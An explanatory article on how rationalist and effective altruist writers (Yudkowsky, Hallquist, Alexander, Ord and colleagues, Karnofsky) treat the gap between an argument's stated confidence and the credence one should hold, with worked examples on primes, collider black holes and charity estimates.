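# Confidence inside and outside an argument in rationalist and effective altruist writing

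## Yudkowsky on certainty and the bet on prime numbers

The distinction between confidence inside and outside an argument comes from informal writing about probability. An argument or a model may put the odds in favor of a claim at a billion to one, and those odds hold if the argument is sound. But arguments are often unsound, and a person who allows for this will usually be much less sure of the claim than the argument alone would warrant. Suppose that one engineering model in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and that one such model puts the chance of an accident at one in a billion. A serious mistake in the model is then a million times more likely than the accident is by the model's estimate.

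Two overlapping online communities spread the distinction between confidence inside and outside an argument. Rationalists, who gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, write about how to reason well under uncertainty, and effective altruists try to find where money and effort do the most good. Scott Alexander named the distinction in 2010. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, had raised the underlying problem in two posts in January 2008, starting with the extreme case of arithmetic.

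### Ten thousand statements

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Infinite Certainty*, separates the truth of a claim from a person's credence in it, which is the probability the person assigns to its being true. Even if no particle has ever exceeded the speed of light, and the limit is absolutely true, physicists could not be absolutely sure of it. Yudkowsky takes the same view of 2 + 2 = 4. He guesses that it is always and exactly true, but he learned it from evidence that he could have hallucinated or misremembered, so his credence should be slightly below 100%.

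Yudkowsky uses calibration, the match between stated confidence and success rate, to say how far short of certainty a belief falls. When a well-calibrated person is 99% confident, they are right 99 times in 100. By this standard, someone who claims 99.99% confidence is claiming that they could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. Yudkowsky allows that 2 + 2 = 4 might reach that level, since it is extremely simple and everybody takes it for granted, but he doubts that "53 is a prime number" could.

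Yudkowsky's doubt depends on the 10,000 statements not all being about prime numbers and on each one needing a new protocol. Someone who ran one correct procedure over 10,000 numbers would get 10,000 right answers, while someone who ran a faulty one might get hundreds wrong for the same reason. Neither run would measure how often a person picks a faulty procedure, which is the risk Yudkowsky has in mind.

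Higher confidence makes the test impractically long. At 99.9999%, the speaker needs a million statements. Yudkowsky estimates that this would take about a year, at one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. At 99.9999999999%, the speaker needs a trillion. He says this would take a hundred human lifetimes, but that is a large underestimate, since at the same pace it would take about 950,000 years.

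### Why certainty lies at infinity

The second post, *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008), argues against complete certainty by changing the scale on which probability is measured. A probability *p* can be written as odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), so that 0.9 becomes 9 to 1. Odds are easy to update on evidence. One multiplies the prior odds, those held before considering the evidence, by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

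Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Yudkowsky follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes in using decibels:

log odds = 10 × log₁₀( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

A claim with a prior probability of 0.0001 has log odds of about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false adds 20 decibels. The total is −20 decibels, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 100, or a credence of about 0.01.

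Distances on the log-odds scale correspond to amounts of evidence. The step from 0.502 to 0.503 looks larger than the step from 0.9999 to 0.99999 on the ordinary scale, but in log odds the first is about 0.02 decibels and the second is 10. Each further nine requires another 10 decibels, but adding nines never brings someone closer to 1, because 1 is at plus infinity and 0 is at minus infinity. Only infinitely strong evidence could move someone to either, and no finite evidence could then move them back. A person with a prior of exactly 0 or 1 therefore cannot learn anything about the claim.

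This is a strong argument against 100%, but not against 99.99%. On the log scale, 99.99% is about 40 decibels, an ordinary finite amount of evidence that a short proof might well supply. A bet seemed to settle whether a proof that 53 is prime supplies that much.

### The bet and Hallquist's reply

Yudkowsky supported his doubt about 53 with an anecdote about another blogger, Peter de Blanc. In a chat on the night of 28 July 2006, which de Blanc (2008) posted on his site, he asked an acquaintance with the screen name SquallMage whether 7 was prime. SquallMage said yes, with probability 1. De Blanc then proposed that SquallMage would owe $100 if he ever found out that 7 was not prime. Asked why, de Blanc said he was trying to swindle SquallMage, or teach him a lesson, and to find out how overconfident people are. The two ruled out technicalities, and SquallMage accepted.

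He accepted 11 and 13 as well, and volunteered 17, 19 and 23. Of the next numbers, he accepted 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47, and refused 27, 33, 39 and 49. Then de Blanc offered 51, which is 3 × 17, and SquallMage accepted it eight seconds later. It was the thirteenth number he had backed, about five minutes after the first, and he protested that he had been awake since the same time the day before.

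A reader of the log asked what SquallMage stood to gain. He stood to gain nothing, because de Blanc offered no payment if the number was prime. Only someone with a credence of exactly 1 could accept without expecting a loss, though at 99.99% the expected loss is one cent. One mistake in thirteen by one exhausted man is weak evidence about anyone's error rate, but the log suggests that he felt about as sure that 51 was prime as he had about 47.

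Chris Hallquist, a LessWrong contributor, thought Yudkowsky had drawn the wrong lesson. *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain That 53 Is Prime* (Hallquist, 2013) begins with a proof that 53 is prime. A composite number must have a prime factor no greater than its square root. Since 53 is less than 64, its square root is less than 8, so only 2, 3, 5 and 7 need checking. The last digit rules out 2 and 5. The nearest multiples of 3 are 51 and 54, and those of 7 are 49 and 56, so neither 3 nor 7 divides 53.

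Hallquist then disputes the inference from the series to the single statement. If a well-calibrated person holds 10,000 independent claims at 99.99%, about one of them should be false. It does not follow that someone who holds one claim at 99.99% must be able to produce 9,999 more of the same quality. Hallquist credits the point to a comment by Stuart Armstrong, who noted that people cannot simply think up statements with the required properties. Anyone who tries gets careless. Hallquist began typing a list of things he was sure of and soon found that he had written 1 + 0 = 10. He argues that SquallMage lost because he did not ask himself whether he was as sure that 51 was prime as he had been about 7, and that his mistake about 51 was no reason to doubt that 7 is prime.

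Hallquist's logic is right, since a list that gets worse as it grows is weak evidence about its first entry. But his reply doesn't explain how people tell the good entries from the bad ones. Feeling sure did not distinguish 47, which is prime, from 51, which is not, but checking the divisors would have. Hallquist's confidence in 53 rests on such a check and, he admits, on having been good at mathematics in school. The 99.99% can therefore be no more reliable than his record at short proofs of this kind, which is narrower than the record Yudkowsky asked for and surely better.

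Hallquist also defended long strings of nines on practical grounds. Novices who learn that nothing is 100% certain tend to say 99% or 99.9% instead, which is far too low for many purposes. A person who ran a 0.1% risk of death every day would on average die in under three years. Hallquist wants people to distinguish claims with a probability of about 1%, claims at about one in a million (roughly the risk of dying on a 100-mile car trip), and claims whose probability is truly negligible, such as demons overrunning the Earth. A commenter under *Infinite Certainty* gave an example where a negligible probability is hard to avoid, that of lightning striking every one of seven billion people tomorrow. Anyone who refused to go below one in 10,000 for that would be plainly wrong.

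A person who starts with a tiny prior can still learn from ordinary evidence. Suppose that a lottery draws one of a million numbers and an announcer, who is right nine times in ten, names the winner. The prior for that number was one in a million, or −60 decibels. But a mistaken announcer could name any of the other numbers, so the announcement is about nine million times likelier if the number won than if it lost. That is almost 70 decibels of evidence, which raises the credence to 90%. A commenter on Hallquist's post used a version of this case to explain why people are right to believe lottery results and doubt miracles. The commenter argued that false reports of miracles are common, while a false report of one particular lottery number is very rare.

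### Tautologies

The standard axioms of probability, due to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, assign probability 1 to the set of all possible outcomes, and a tautology such as "A or not A" has probability 1 for the same reason. Yudkowsky grants in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* that without 1 mathematicians would have to rederive every theorem that relies on the probabilities of all the possibilities adding up to 1. He answers that in the real world nobody has a complete list of possibilities. A die can land on its edge, or a meteor can hit it. One could add a special symbol for everything one has not considered. Yudkowsky would prefer a theory that needs no such symbol, but he does not supply such a theory.

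In the comments under *Infinite Certainty*, a reader whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul offered the law of non-contradiction as an example of certainty. The law says that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Anyone who gives it up can prove anything, and probability theory depends on it. Yudkowsky asked whether Paul would still hold out if every mathematician on Earth laughed at him and offered to explain the truth over a couple of hours. If not, Paul's credence was below 1. Paul's next example was the probability of A given A, which is 1 by definition. Yudkowsky said that this one gave him the most trouble, but he decided that it was only a ratio of two equal probabilities, which people happen to write with the symbol for a probability. Another commenter replied that such conditional probabilities obey Kolmogorov's axioms like any others.

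Yudkowsky's answer is weak as mathematics, because his opponents were relying on the standard theory and he only hoped to replace it. His answer is stronger if read as a claim about people. The probability calculus can give a tautology probability 1 while the person using it remains slightly unsure that the sentence is a tautology, because people misread sentences and misapply rules.

Radical doubt about one's own reasoning matters little for action. One commenter supposed a small chance *p* that a person's reasoning is completely broken, so that no action looks better than any other in that case. An action's expected value is the sum of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. The difference in expected value between two actions is then (1 − *p*) times what it would be with sound reasoning, so the better action stays better. Another commenter replied that this argument covers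 cases such as a deceiving demon but leaves out everyday mistakes. If someone calculates that 51 is prime and then learns that the calculation contained an error, betting that 51 is prime is no longer a good bet. Everyday mistakes are the ones that bear on a figure like 99.99%, and psychologists have counted them.

### How often people are wrong when they are nearly sure

Yudkowsky discusses the experiments in a book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), rather than in his post. The chapter relies on a 1977 study by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. Their subjects chose the more frequent of two causes of death and gave the odds that they had chosen correctly. Up to odds of 3 to 1, the subjects were right about as often as their odds implied. At higher odds, their accuracy barely rose with their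 confidence. The last two columns below convert the claims and the results into log odds.

| Odds the subjects gave | Accuracy needed | Accuracy observed | Log odds claimed | Log odds achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% | 20 dB | 4 dB |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% | 30 dB | 6 dB |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% | 40 dB | 8 dB |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 99.9999% or more | 90% | 60 dB or more | 10 dB |

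Almost a quarter of the judgments in this study were at odds above 100 to 1. Many of the errors shared a source. Thirty per cent of respondents gave odds of more than 50 to 1 to the false claim that homicides outnumber suicides, and newspapers report homicides far more often than suicides.

In other experiments, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, on questions such as total American egg production. The true value fell outside the range in 426 of 1,000 cases, when it should have done so in about 20. When another group gave values they would find "astonishingly" low or high, the true value still fell outside 38% of the time.

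None of this limits how confident someone can be that 53 is prime. The subjects judged obscure facts from memory, and *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, notes that general-knowledge questions produce relatively high overconfidence. Overconfident people are wrong more often than their stated confidence implies. Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, who regularly learn how their judgments turned out, show little or no overconfidence.

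Professional standing without that kind of feedback seems to help much less. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements about international affairs were true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. These were quick survey answers, so they reflect intuition more than considered analysis. Two minutes of training reduced the overconfidence significantly.

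Forecasts can also be underconfident. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examined prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts on future events and the price serves as a probability. Political prices were often too close to 50%. The study corrects them by multiplying their log odds. In its example for politics, the multiplier is about 1.83, which would turn a price of 90% into roughly 98%. Weather markets shortly before the event were, if anything, too extreme. Someone who moved every forecast toward 50% to correct for overconfidence would make the political ones worse.

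### Errors in published proofs

Extreme confidence seems most justified in mathematics, but few people have measured how justified it is. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, finds that the evidence is almost entirely anecdotal. In one anecdote, the seventeenth-century mathematician Marin Mersenne believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. Nobody factored it until 1903, when the mathematician Frank Cole showed that it is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

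The closest thing to a count of errors in published papers is in *Errors in Proofs*, by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Lamport went through 51 reviews that the mathematician George Bergman, a careful reader, had written for *Mathematical Reviews*, and judged that exactly a third of the papers contained an error. The sample is small and, because it comes from one reviewer, probably not typical, but it makes an error rate of one in 10,000 very hard to believe.

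But a theorem can be true even if its proof is wrong, and Branwen thinks wrong proofs are much more common than wrong theorems. When a German publisher prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting mistakes in them, and every theorem but one survived without major changes. An editor at *Mathematical Reviews* reportedly held that perhaps half the proofs of new results were wrong, although most of the results were true. Mathematicians seem to have a sense of what is true that does not depend on the written argument. The error rate of proofs therefore overstates the chance that a proved claim is false, but nobody knows by how much.

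Errors in proofs can have serious consequences. A list of faulty proofs compiled by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein includes a 2004 security proof for OCB2, an encryption scheme that became an international standard. In 2018 two researchers found an error in the proof and presented practical attacks on the scheme. Branwen argues that as long as mathematical arguments are sometimes wrong, their error rate limits how confident anyone can be that an extremely unlikely catastrophe will not happen.

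Yudkowsky's chapter makes an exception to this kind of doubt for very small probabilities that come from a precise model with a long record of confirmation. Experts who have put an event at one in a million, even by strict calculation, have undoubtedly been wrong more often than one time in a million. But a lottery ticket's chance of winning is about what the combinatorics give, since otherwise the sellers would go broke.

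He also worried that readers would use the research, which he called "dangerous knowledge", to discount an opponent's certainty but forget it when considering their own. If expert opinion deserves less weight than readers had thought, so do their own opinions, and it should take less evidence to change them. A reader who applies the finding only to other people becomes slower to learn and, in Yudkowsky's view, would have been better off never hearing of calibration.

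## The collider, the election model and the creationist's number: Alexander's 2010 post

Yudkowsky asked how sure anyone can be of a simple truth, such as that 53 is prime. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), Scott Alexander, who then wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, considered arguments that give extreme odds for their conclusions. The post begins with an imaginary election.

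### The election model

Suppose FiveThirtyEight, a website that forecasts elections from polls, builds a model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Alexander thinks a reader who knows nothing else about the race should put the incumbent's chance much lower. Political scientists sometimes write models that have nothing to do with reality, programmers introduce bugs, and staff publish results next to the wrong candidate's name. Each of these errors happens more often than once in a billion times.

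The model's figure is the inside probability, and the credence that remains after allowing for flaws is the outside probability. Alexander calls them internal and external confidence. He gives no formula, but his argument implies one:

outside probability = P(sound) × inside probability + P(flawed) × probability if flawed

If a reader sees a 1% chance that the model is worthless, and in that case falls back on the prior, which Alexander sets at 50%, the outside probability that the incumbent wins is 0.99 × 0.999999999 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 99.5%. The incumbent then has a 1 in 200 chance of losing, five million times what the model implies, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is worthless. Alexander mentions in a footnote that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time. With that as the prior, the chance of losing drops to 1 in 1,000, still a million times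 the model's figure.

Alexander's distinction differs from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "inside view" and "outside view", which are two ways of making a forecast, one from the details of the case and the other from how similar cases turned out. A record of similar cases can help estimate P(flawed), but the outside probability also depends on the argument's own result.

Alexander argues that it takes information to move someone away from a prior, and that poor information moves them less. He is answering the objection that a faulty model's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, so its errors should cancel. On that view, a bug might have hidden a true figure of 999,999,999,999 in a trillion. Alexander imagines that the same odds came from an insane person who hallucinated an angel announcing them. Nobody would accept the figure on the grounds that it could just as easily be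 too low.

The arithmetic also supports Alexander's argument, because errors that are symmetrical in log odds do not cancel in probability. If the model is equally likely to overstate or understate the chance of defeat by a factor of 1,000, the true chance is either one in a trillion or one in a million. The average is about one in two million, 500 times the model's figure of one in a billion.

Lottery tickets are an exception. If Bob holds one of a billion tickets, his chance of winning is one in a billion. The lottery may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think that someone rigged it for Bob than for anybody else. His chance is therefore still one in a billion if the model is flawed, so doubting the model doesn't change the estimate.

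The exception holds only for flaws that don't change the number of tickets or winners. Alexander concedes that the organizers might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways. He thinks the chance of this is probably greater than one in a billion, in which case it accounts for most of Bob's chance of winning. A commenter added that one might have misheard "million" as "billion". A 1% chance of that would make Bob about eleven times as likely to win.

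### The collider

Alexander's real example came from a LessWrong thread about Pascal's mugging, a case in which a baseless claim about enormous stakes dominates an expected-value calculation. The thread had turned to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator that CERN built near Geneva. Some people feared that it would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Everyone in the discussion put the risk below one in a million; one commenter put it at 1 in 3 × 10²² and another at 1 in 10²⁵.

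Both relied on cosmic rays, which are particles that strike the Earth from space. The most energetic produce collisions of more than 100 trillion electronvolts (TeV), while the collider's maximum is 14 TeV. If such collisions could destroy the planet, they should have done so long ago.

The commenter who gave 1 in 3 × 10²² had counted the collisions of this kind that the Earth has survived in 4.5 billion years, which by the commenter's own estimate equal only about a million LHC programs. Even if the argument were perfect, the Earth's survival alone would support only an upper limit of roughly one in a million on the risk from the whole program. The commenter also cited the survival of the stars, which would lower that limit enormously.

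Alexander questioned the argument's premises. The argument works only if cosmic-ray collisions are like the collider's in every way that matters and physicists understand cosmic rays properly. It also requires, he adds, that he is not on drugs and mistaking a package of M&Ms for an intelligent argument. Each of these assumptions has a greater than 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being false.

In the thread he had tried to convey what a probability of 1 in 3 × 10²² would mean. He imagined a physicist who is infallible while sane but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a psychotic break. The physicist announces that the collider will destroy the world, and an equally reliable psychiatrist certifies that the physicist is sane. Someone who started with that probability of disaster should still conclude that both have gone mad.

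The cosmic-ray argument did have a gap. Giddings and Mangano (2008) examined the argument for CERN in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything the collision creates flies on at close to the speed of light. The collider smashes two beams together head-on, so some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The Earth's survival is therefore reassuring only about black holes that would have stopped inside it. Electrically charged ones would stop in the Earth or, if heavier, in the Sun, but neutral ones would pass through both.

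The gap matters only if three unlikely things are all true: the collider makes black holes, they are stable, and they lose their charge anyway. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost instantly through the radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but do not evaporate.

They still closed the gap. Theories that allow black holes at the collider add extra dimensions of space, which make gravity unusually strong at short range. The longer that range, the faster a trapped black hole would grow. If the range is below about 20 nanometers, a black hole would take longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to become dangerous. If it is above about 1.5 nanometers, cosmic rays would also have created black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop neutral ones.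 Those black holes would have destroyed the stars long ago, yet astronomers observe such stars that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case remains. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, later used the same kinds of star to assess a proposed 100 TeV collider.

Alexander thought the gap in the argument was predictable. The argument was a simple one in a complex field and tried to prove a negative, and he considered it presumptuous to be more than 99% sure that it was flawless. The episode supports him on that, but it is much weaker evidence that the collider was dangerous, because the gap was narrow and the conclusion still held.

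### How far one argument can move a probability

Alexander concludes from this figure that an argument one trusts at 99% can lower the probability of the event it argues against by a factor of 100 at most, whatever number the argument produces. In the formula, if the argument makes disaster practically impossible when it is sound, only the second term is left, which is 1% of the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed.

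A person's final probability depends on their prior. A prior of one in 1,000 becomes one in 100,000, and a prior of one in a billion becomes one in 100 billion. A second, independent argument of the same quality divides each of these by 100 again. The rule therefore limits how far one argument can shift a person's probability, but it does not set a minimum for the final probability.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong does make some very low probabilities hard to justify. Physicists have not published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Reaching that figure from a prior of one in 1,000 would take 19 independent arguments, each trusted at 99%.

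Independent arguments are also hard to find. The original cosmic-ray argument and the one about white dwarfs both depend on measurements of cosmic rays. If half of the errors that would invalidate the first would also invalidate the second, adding the second only halves the remaining risk, from one in 100,000 to one in 200,000.

The hundredfold rule assumes that a failed argument returns a person to their prior. This is reasonable for a bug or a typing error, which carries no information about black holes. But some flaws would raise the estimated risk above the prior, as would happen if the argument failed because black holes do not evaporate. Suppose the prior is one in 1,000 and the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, but a flaw would mean a one in ten chance of disaster. The outside probability is then still at least one in 1,000, so the argument has not lowered it below the prior.

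### What to expect if the safety argument fails

Two years before Alexander's post, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) set out the same formula in *Probing the Improbable* and applied it to the same collider. Alexander does not cite the paper, but commenters linked to it under his post. In the paper's main example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total is just over one in a million. The paper separates three places where an argument can go wrong: the underlying theory, the model built on it, and the calculations. For the LHC, it assumes that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability of disaster would then have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in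 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no argument for putting that chance so low, and concluded that CERN's safety report should not be treated as final.

The safety case for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, had also been flawed. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone able to look at the evidence must live on a planet that survived, however rare such planets are. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held despite the faulty argument, as it had with the LHC.

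A commenter under Alexander's post offered the kind of argument that Ord and colleagues had found missing. Established physics does not predict black holes at the collider's energies. Only speculative theories do, and they also predict that the black holes evaporate. If those theories are wrong, the collider will most likely produce no black holes. A disaster requires a theory to be right that black holes form but wrong that they evaporate.

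This is a good reason to assign a very small chance to disaster given a flaw, but not a zero chance. A theory can be partly right, and Giddings and Mangano examined that case. There may also be dangers that nobody has thought of. Before the collider started, Ord stressed in *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a post on the Practical Ethics blog, that physicists already knew their theories were incomplete, since relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together. He noted that physicists of the late nineteenth century would have calculated that lasers were impossible.

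But lasers did not destroy the world, and the history of physics is much better evidence that new experiments bring surprises than that those surprises are fatal. One participant in the LessWrong discussions objected to comparing the destruction of the world with absurdities such as the collider producing dragons, arguing that many different upheavals in physics would end the world, while only a very peculiar one would make a dragon. That is a reason to think destruction more likely than dragons, but it doesn't give a probability for either.

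Ord and colleagues credited Giddings and Mangano with reducing the chance that the whole safety case was unsound, because each of their arguments covers the case where the previous one fails. If black holes do not evaporate, they probably keep their charge and stop in the Earth or the Sun. If they lose their charge, the evidence comes from dense stars.

### Whether there is a lowest reasonable probability

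In 2008, Yudkowsky thought one in a million was too high an estimate of the risk that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would destroy the world, since he would much rather run it than press a button with a known one in a million chance of doing so. But he also doubted that he could make a million statements as safe as "the LHC will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once, which was his own test for that level of confidence.

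A commenter pointed out that these answers conflict. If Yudkowsky faced a million risks that he rated like the collider, he would prefer any particular one to the button but prefer the button to one chosen at random. If he expects more than one of the million statements to be false, the average risk must be greater than one in a million, so the risks cannot all be below that.

Yudkowsky found another inconsistency when he asked how many breakdowns would make him suspect that the collider was deadly. The idea was that if a working collider would destroy the world, the only survivors would be people whose collider had failed. If each breakdown had a 50% chance of happening naturally, he suspected that 20 in a row would make him want to bet on a twenty-first. The chance of 20 such breakdowns happening naturally is about one in a million, so his instinct implied a prior of about that size that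 the collider was deadly. He did not know which way to resolve the conflict, though he still thought that stopping the LHC was not worth the money or political effort.

One participant in that discussion proposed a rule of thumb. Minority views in science sometimes prove right, perhaps one time in 1,000, so the collider risk could be given the same probability. Another answered that the rule contradicts itself if applied generally. If 1,001 mutually incompatible theories of how the Earth will end each get at least one chance in 1,000, the total exceeds 100%. The first participant accepted this and said the rule was only a starting guess.

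Alexander never proposed the universal floor that the contradiction rules out. He allows in his post that very complex situations, or ones with many mutually exclusive outcomes, may justify odds of 1 in 10²⁰. When someone in the earlier thread asked for his lower limit, he said it depended on the claim. He would go below 1 in 3 × 10²² for the chance that an atom drawn at random from the universe is one particular atom on his fingertip. He would go equally low for the collider creating a hamster in a tutu that fights the ghost of Alexander the Great with a lightsaber. Each added detail rules out more alternatives, whereas "the Earth is destroyed" has hardly any details.

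The same reasoning offers an answer to Yudkowsky's difficulty. Even if the risks in the portfolio average more than one in a million, some of them can be below that. Someone who can tell the stronger safety arguments from the weaker ones may put the collider below the average and other risks above it, but they need some reason for the ranking besides feeling surer about the collider.

### The creationist's number

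Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist's calculation from an online debate about creationism. The creationist assumed that a living cell needs 60,000 proteins in about 100 combinations, and put the odds of their coming together by chance at 1 in 10^4,478,296. He or she concluded that God made the cell, with odds of 10^4,478,296 to 1 in favor.

Alexander called this "possibly the most wrong anyone has ever been." Someone who had made one statement every Planck interval (the smallest unit of time that physicists commonly use) since the Big Bang without ever being wrong would have justified odds of only about 10⁶¹ to 1. On Yudkowsky's scale, the creationist was claiming almost 45 million decibels of evidence.

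The creationist's arithmetic is probably right. The inside probability, the chance that a cell assembles itself in a single random step, may well be as tiny as the creationist says. But the conclusion depends on the chance that cells arise without a designer by any route, and the calculation leaves out gradual routes, in which simpler molecules first copy themselves and selection then acts on the copies.

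The formula shows how much this omission matters. Suppose the creationist is 99.9% sure that, without a designer, a cell could only form in one random step, and that any other natural process, if possible, would produce cells half the time. The probability of cells without a designer is then at least 1 in 2,000, so their existence favors design by at most 2,000 to 1. Biologists have good reasons to give gradual processes far more than a 0.1% chance, which reduces the factor to almost nothing. More accurate protein counts would not have helped the creationist, because the error was in the model's assumptions.

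### Doubting the doubt

The argument for allowing for flaws in arguments might itself be flawed, and a commenter under the post turned this into a regress. In the commenter's example, someone is 90% sure that an object belongs to a certain category, then learns that the method behind that figure is wrong one time in ten. The commenter multiplied 90% by 90% to get 81%. Applying the same doubt to the new figure gives 72.9%, and further repetition moves it toward zero.

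The multiplication leaves out half of the formula, which is the chance that the object belongs to the category even if the method is wrong. With a prior of 50%, the first step gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86%, and the next gives about 82%. Repeated doubt moves the person back toward the 50% prior, not toward certainty that the claim is false.

Even that is too pessimistic because, as another commenter objected, it counts the same evidence twice. If the estimate of P(flawed) already covers mistakes in the method, thinking about those mistakes again is no reason to lower the figure further. Discovering a new kind of mistake does justify a change, but the regress needs an endless supply of new mistakes, each as serious as the last.

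Ord and colleagues applied the test to their own paper. They supposed, very pessimistically, that there was a 90% chance that their method was wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The report's figure is one in a billion and their method gives one in a million, so the combined estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still about 100 times the report's figure.

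## Charity estimates and Pascal's mugging: Karnofsky's 2011 post

In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he distrusted calculations in which one charity did vastly more good per dollar than the rest. He was dealing with the opposite kind of extreme result from Alexander, who was concerned with arguments that make a disaster look almost impossible.

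### Ranking charities by rough estimates

The calculations ranked charities by expected value. A program with a 10% chance of saving 50 lives and a 90% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of five lives. Karnofsky objected to donors who multiplied several rough guesses together and took the product literally because they considered it as likely to be too low as too high. He did not object to maximizing expected value itself.

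One of his examples was a 2010 argument by Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes donations to effective charities. Crouch defended Deworm the World, which spent about 74% of its money on treatment programs for parasitic worms in Kenya and India. Deworming cost $3.40 for each year of healthy life gained, according to a set of estimates called DCP2. Crouch assumed that the charity wasted the other 26% of its money, which raised the cost to $4.60, still slightly below the most optimistic DCP2 figure of $5 for treating tuberculosis. He concluded that donors could recommend the charity without finding out what the other 26% achieved.

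Crouch allowed generously for waste but not for the chance that the $3.40 figure was wrong. In 2011, soon after Karnofsky's post, GiveWell reported major problems in the DCP2 estimates.

Errors that are equally likely in either direction cancel if a donor supports every charity, but not if the donor picks the one with the highest estimate. Imagine 100 equally good charities, each with an unbiased estimate whose error has a standard deviation of one unit. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 units too high on average, because it belongs to the charity with the largest upward error. Rougher estimates make this gap larger. The effect is known as the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) recounts that the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described it formally in 2006.

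Karnofsky did not use that term, but he had similar worries. Someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit might make a wild guess that the money would save two lives if spent on medical research. Taking that guess literally would mean letting the child drown. Charities would also have no reason to disclose how they worked if donors rewarded them for the theoretical value of their programs.

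### Three perfect reviews

Karnofsky thought the purest demonstration was a choice between two restaurants, a new one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The older one is clearly the better bet, but anyone who takes the averages literally will choose the new one.

BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers by users' reviews, handled this problem with a formula:

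weighted rank = ( *v* / (*v* + *m*) ) × *R* + ( *m* / (*v* + *m*) ) × *C*

*v* is the number of reviews, *R* is their average, and *C* is the average across the list, which was 3.66 at the time. The site set *m* to 10, which amounts to starting every beer with ten reviews at the list average. With those settings, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

BeerAdvocate gave no justification for choosing 10. Karnofsky believed that the site had once used a higher number, and that lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones when the site lowered it. The choice barely matters for the two restaurants, since the older one ranks higher whenever *m* is above about 0.7. The method is harder to apply to charities, because they have no reviews to count and it is unclear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities.

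### The Bayesian adjustment

Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to write up the mathematics of a more general version. Suppose that the true values of charities follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. This is the prior. An estimate *x* of one charity's value has a normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. By Bayes's rule, the probability density of a true value *t*, given the estimate, is proportional to

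exp( −(*t* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*² ) × exp( −(*x* − *t*)² / 2*s*² )

The product is another bell curve. Its peak, which is also its mean, lies where the pull of the prior equals the pull of the estimate, at (*t* − *μ*) / *σ*² = (*x* − *t*) / *s*². Solving for *t* gives

adjusted value = ( *μ* / *σ*² + *x* / *s*² ) / ( 1 / *σ*² + 1 / *s*² )

This is the average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). BeerAdvocate's formula is a special case in which *m* is the variance of individual reviews divided by the variance between beers.

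In Karnofsky's illustrations, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of *s*, the adjusted value is 10 / (1 + *s*²). This is 9.9 when *s* is 0.1, 5 when *s* is 1, and about 0.1 when *s* is 10.

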